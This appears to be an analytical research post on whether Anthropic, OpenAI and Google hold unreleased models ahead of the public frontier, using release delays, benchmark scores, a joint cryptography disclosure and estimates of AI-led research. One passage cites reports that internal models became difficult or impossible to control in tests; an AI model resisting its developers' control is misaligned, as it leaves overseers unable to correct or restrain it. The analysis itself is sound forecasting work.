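lead in the laboratory = lead at release + leader's delay − follower's delay.

GPT-4's lead at release was 352 days, and OpenAI had held the model for 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic had held Claude 3 Opus for 60 days (a made-up figure), OpenAI's real lead, counting both delays, would have been 510 days, or about 17 months. If Anthropic had also waited 218 days, the real lead would have been 352 days.

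At 14 ECI points a year, a delay of 114 days corresponds to 4.4 points and a delay of 218 days to 8.4. A company could therefore easily have an unreleased model several points better than its public one. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November, but public scores would not show a difference of that size between their makers' unreleased models.

#### The reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

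There is some evidence that the companies' internal models are well ahead. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, saying that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely.

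The sources are anonymous, and people worried about a technology may overstate its power. But some of the models' capabilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

The reports suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may both have unreleased models well ahead of the public frontier, which would leave companies without such models further behind than they look. The reports don't show which of the two is ahead. Mills gives no scores and describes both companies in much the same terms. The mathematical results can't be used to rank them because each company chose its own problems and announced its own successes.

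The companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, outsiders would learn less and less from public scores about who leads, and rivals that depend on distillation would fall behind. According to Mills, OpenAI says new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anthropic adds that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

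### Two companies find weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a rare public sign of what their unreleased models could do. They disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing the models.

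The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies told the US government first. The companies intend to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

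Anthropic and OpenAI may be level, but one could also be a few months ahead. A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong the evidence is. Suppose that a company with a good enough model takes two months on average to find such a weakness, and that the wait follows an exponential distribution. If both companies got a good enough model on the same day, they would make their discoveries within three months of each other 78% of the time. This would fall to 29% if one company got it four months before the other, and to about 0.5% if one got it a year before.

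Two discoveries within three months of each other are strong evidence against a one-year lead in this skill. They favour parity over a four-month lead by less than three to one, which is weak evidence and would not persuade anyone with good reasons to believe in that lead. The companies have withheld the exact dates, and "recent months" could mean more than three.

The model also assumes that neither discovery made the other more likely. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, but every competitor could learn from the announcement that AI could make progress in cryptography. A company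 that starts looking because a rival has succeeded may be less capable than the rival. Alternatively, OpenAI may have made its discovery first.

The joint statement also doesn't specify whether the companies found the same weaknesses, how much the researchers contributed, or how much computing each search took, all of which a comparison would need. One model might have found a weakness in a day with little help, and the other after weeks of expert guidance. The statement doesn't mention Google, which may have found nothing, not looked, or not disclosed what it found.

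Anthropic and OpenAI evidently don't expect to be the only ones with such models for long, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". If their internal models are about four months ahead of the public ones, and the best open-weight model is another three months behind, anyone could have a model as good about seven months after the two companies did. If the open-weight lag is instead six to seven months, as it is for cyber, the total is ten or eleven months. Either figure is short compared with the years organisations normally take to replace their cryptography.

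### Whether AI-assisted research could widen the gap

All these catch-up times come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over more of it, leads could start to grow, and past catch-up times would be a poor guide.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents and use of computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February.

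The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous on none of it.

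Claude was rating its own usefulness, so the figure could be too high. It also measures a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the roughly 64% of the work that Claude helps with also went 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 1.9.

This is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

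Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, Anthropic believes it knows things about research that its rivals don't, and that knowledge could make a lead last longer.

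#### Google's different account

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

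In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used looser language than the October report did. AI could also have contributed a lot to recent models without speeding up overall progress, if other sources of improvement were becoming harder to find.

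Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly because Google counted code changes that needed any human contribution, while Anthropic counted research tasks that Claude led under supervision. A task that Claude leads could still include code changes that a person steered.

If Anthropic really had doubled its pace while Google had not, a lasting lead would be plausible. If the leader gained 28 ECI points a year and a rival starting three points behind gained 14, the rival would be 17 points behind after a year, and its lag would have grown from a little over one month to more than seven. If both gained 28 points a year, the gap would stay at three points.

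#### No widening yet in the public scores

The public data show little sign of such a split in the first eight months of 2026. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's best score had risen by 12.5 points since the end of 2025, Alibaba's by almost 12, Moonshot's by 11, and xAI's and DeepSeek's by about 9 each. OpenAI's had risen by nearly 7 and Google's by 4, though both had started the year ahead of Anthropic. DeepSeek was 8.6 points behind the leader at the end of 2025 and 7.3 behind in September.

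The test is still early, because Claude led hardly any of Anthropic's research at the start of that period. Followers may also have improved more on public benchmarks than elsewhere. Raschka's is the closest public measure for the period since September. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3, whereas a widening gap would have increased the lag.

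Public scores might not show that a leading company's research was speeding up, particularly if the company didn't release its best models. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The same assessment at OpenAI and Google, repeated every few months, could show whether one company was speeding up relative to the others. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.
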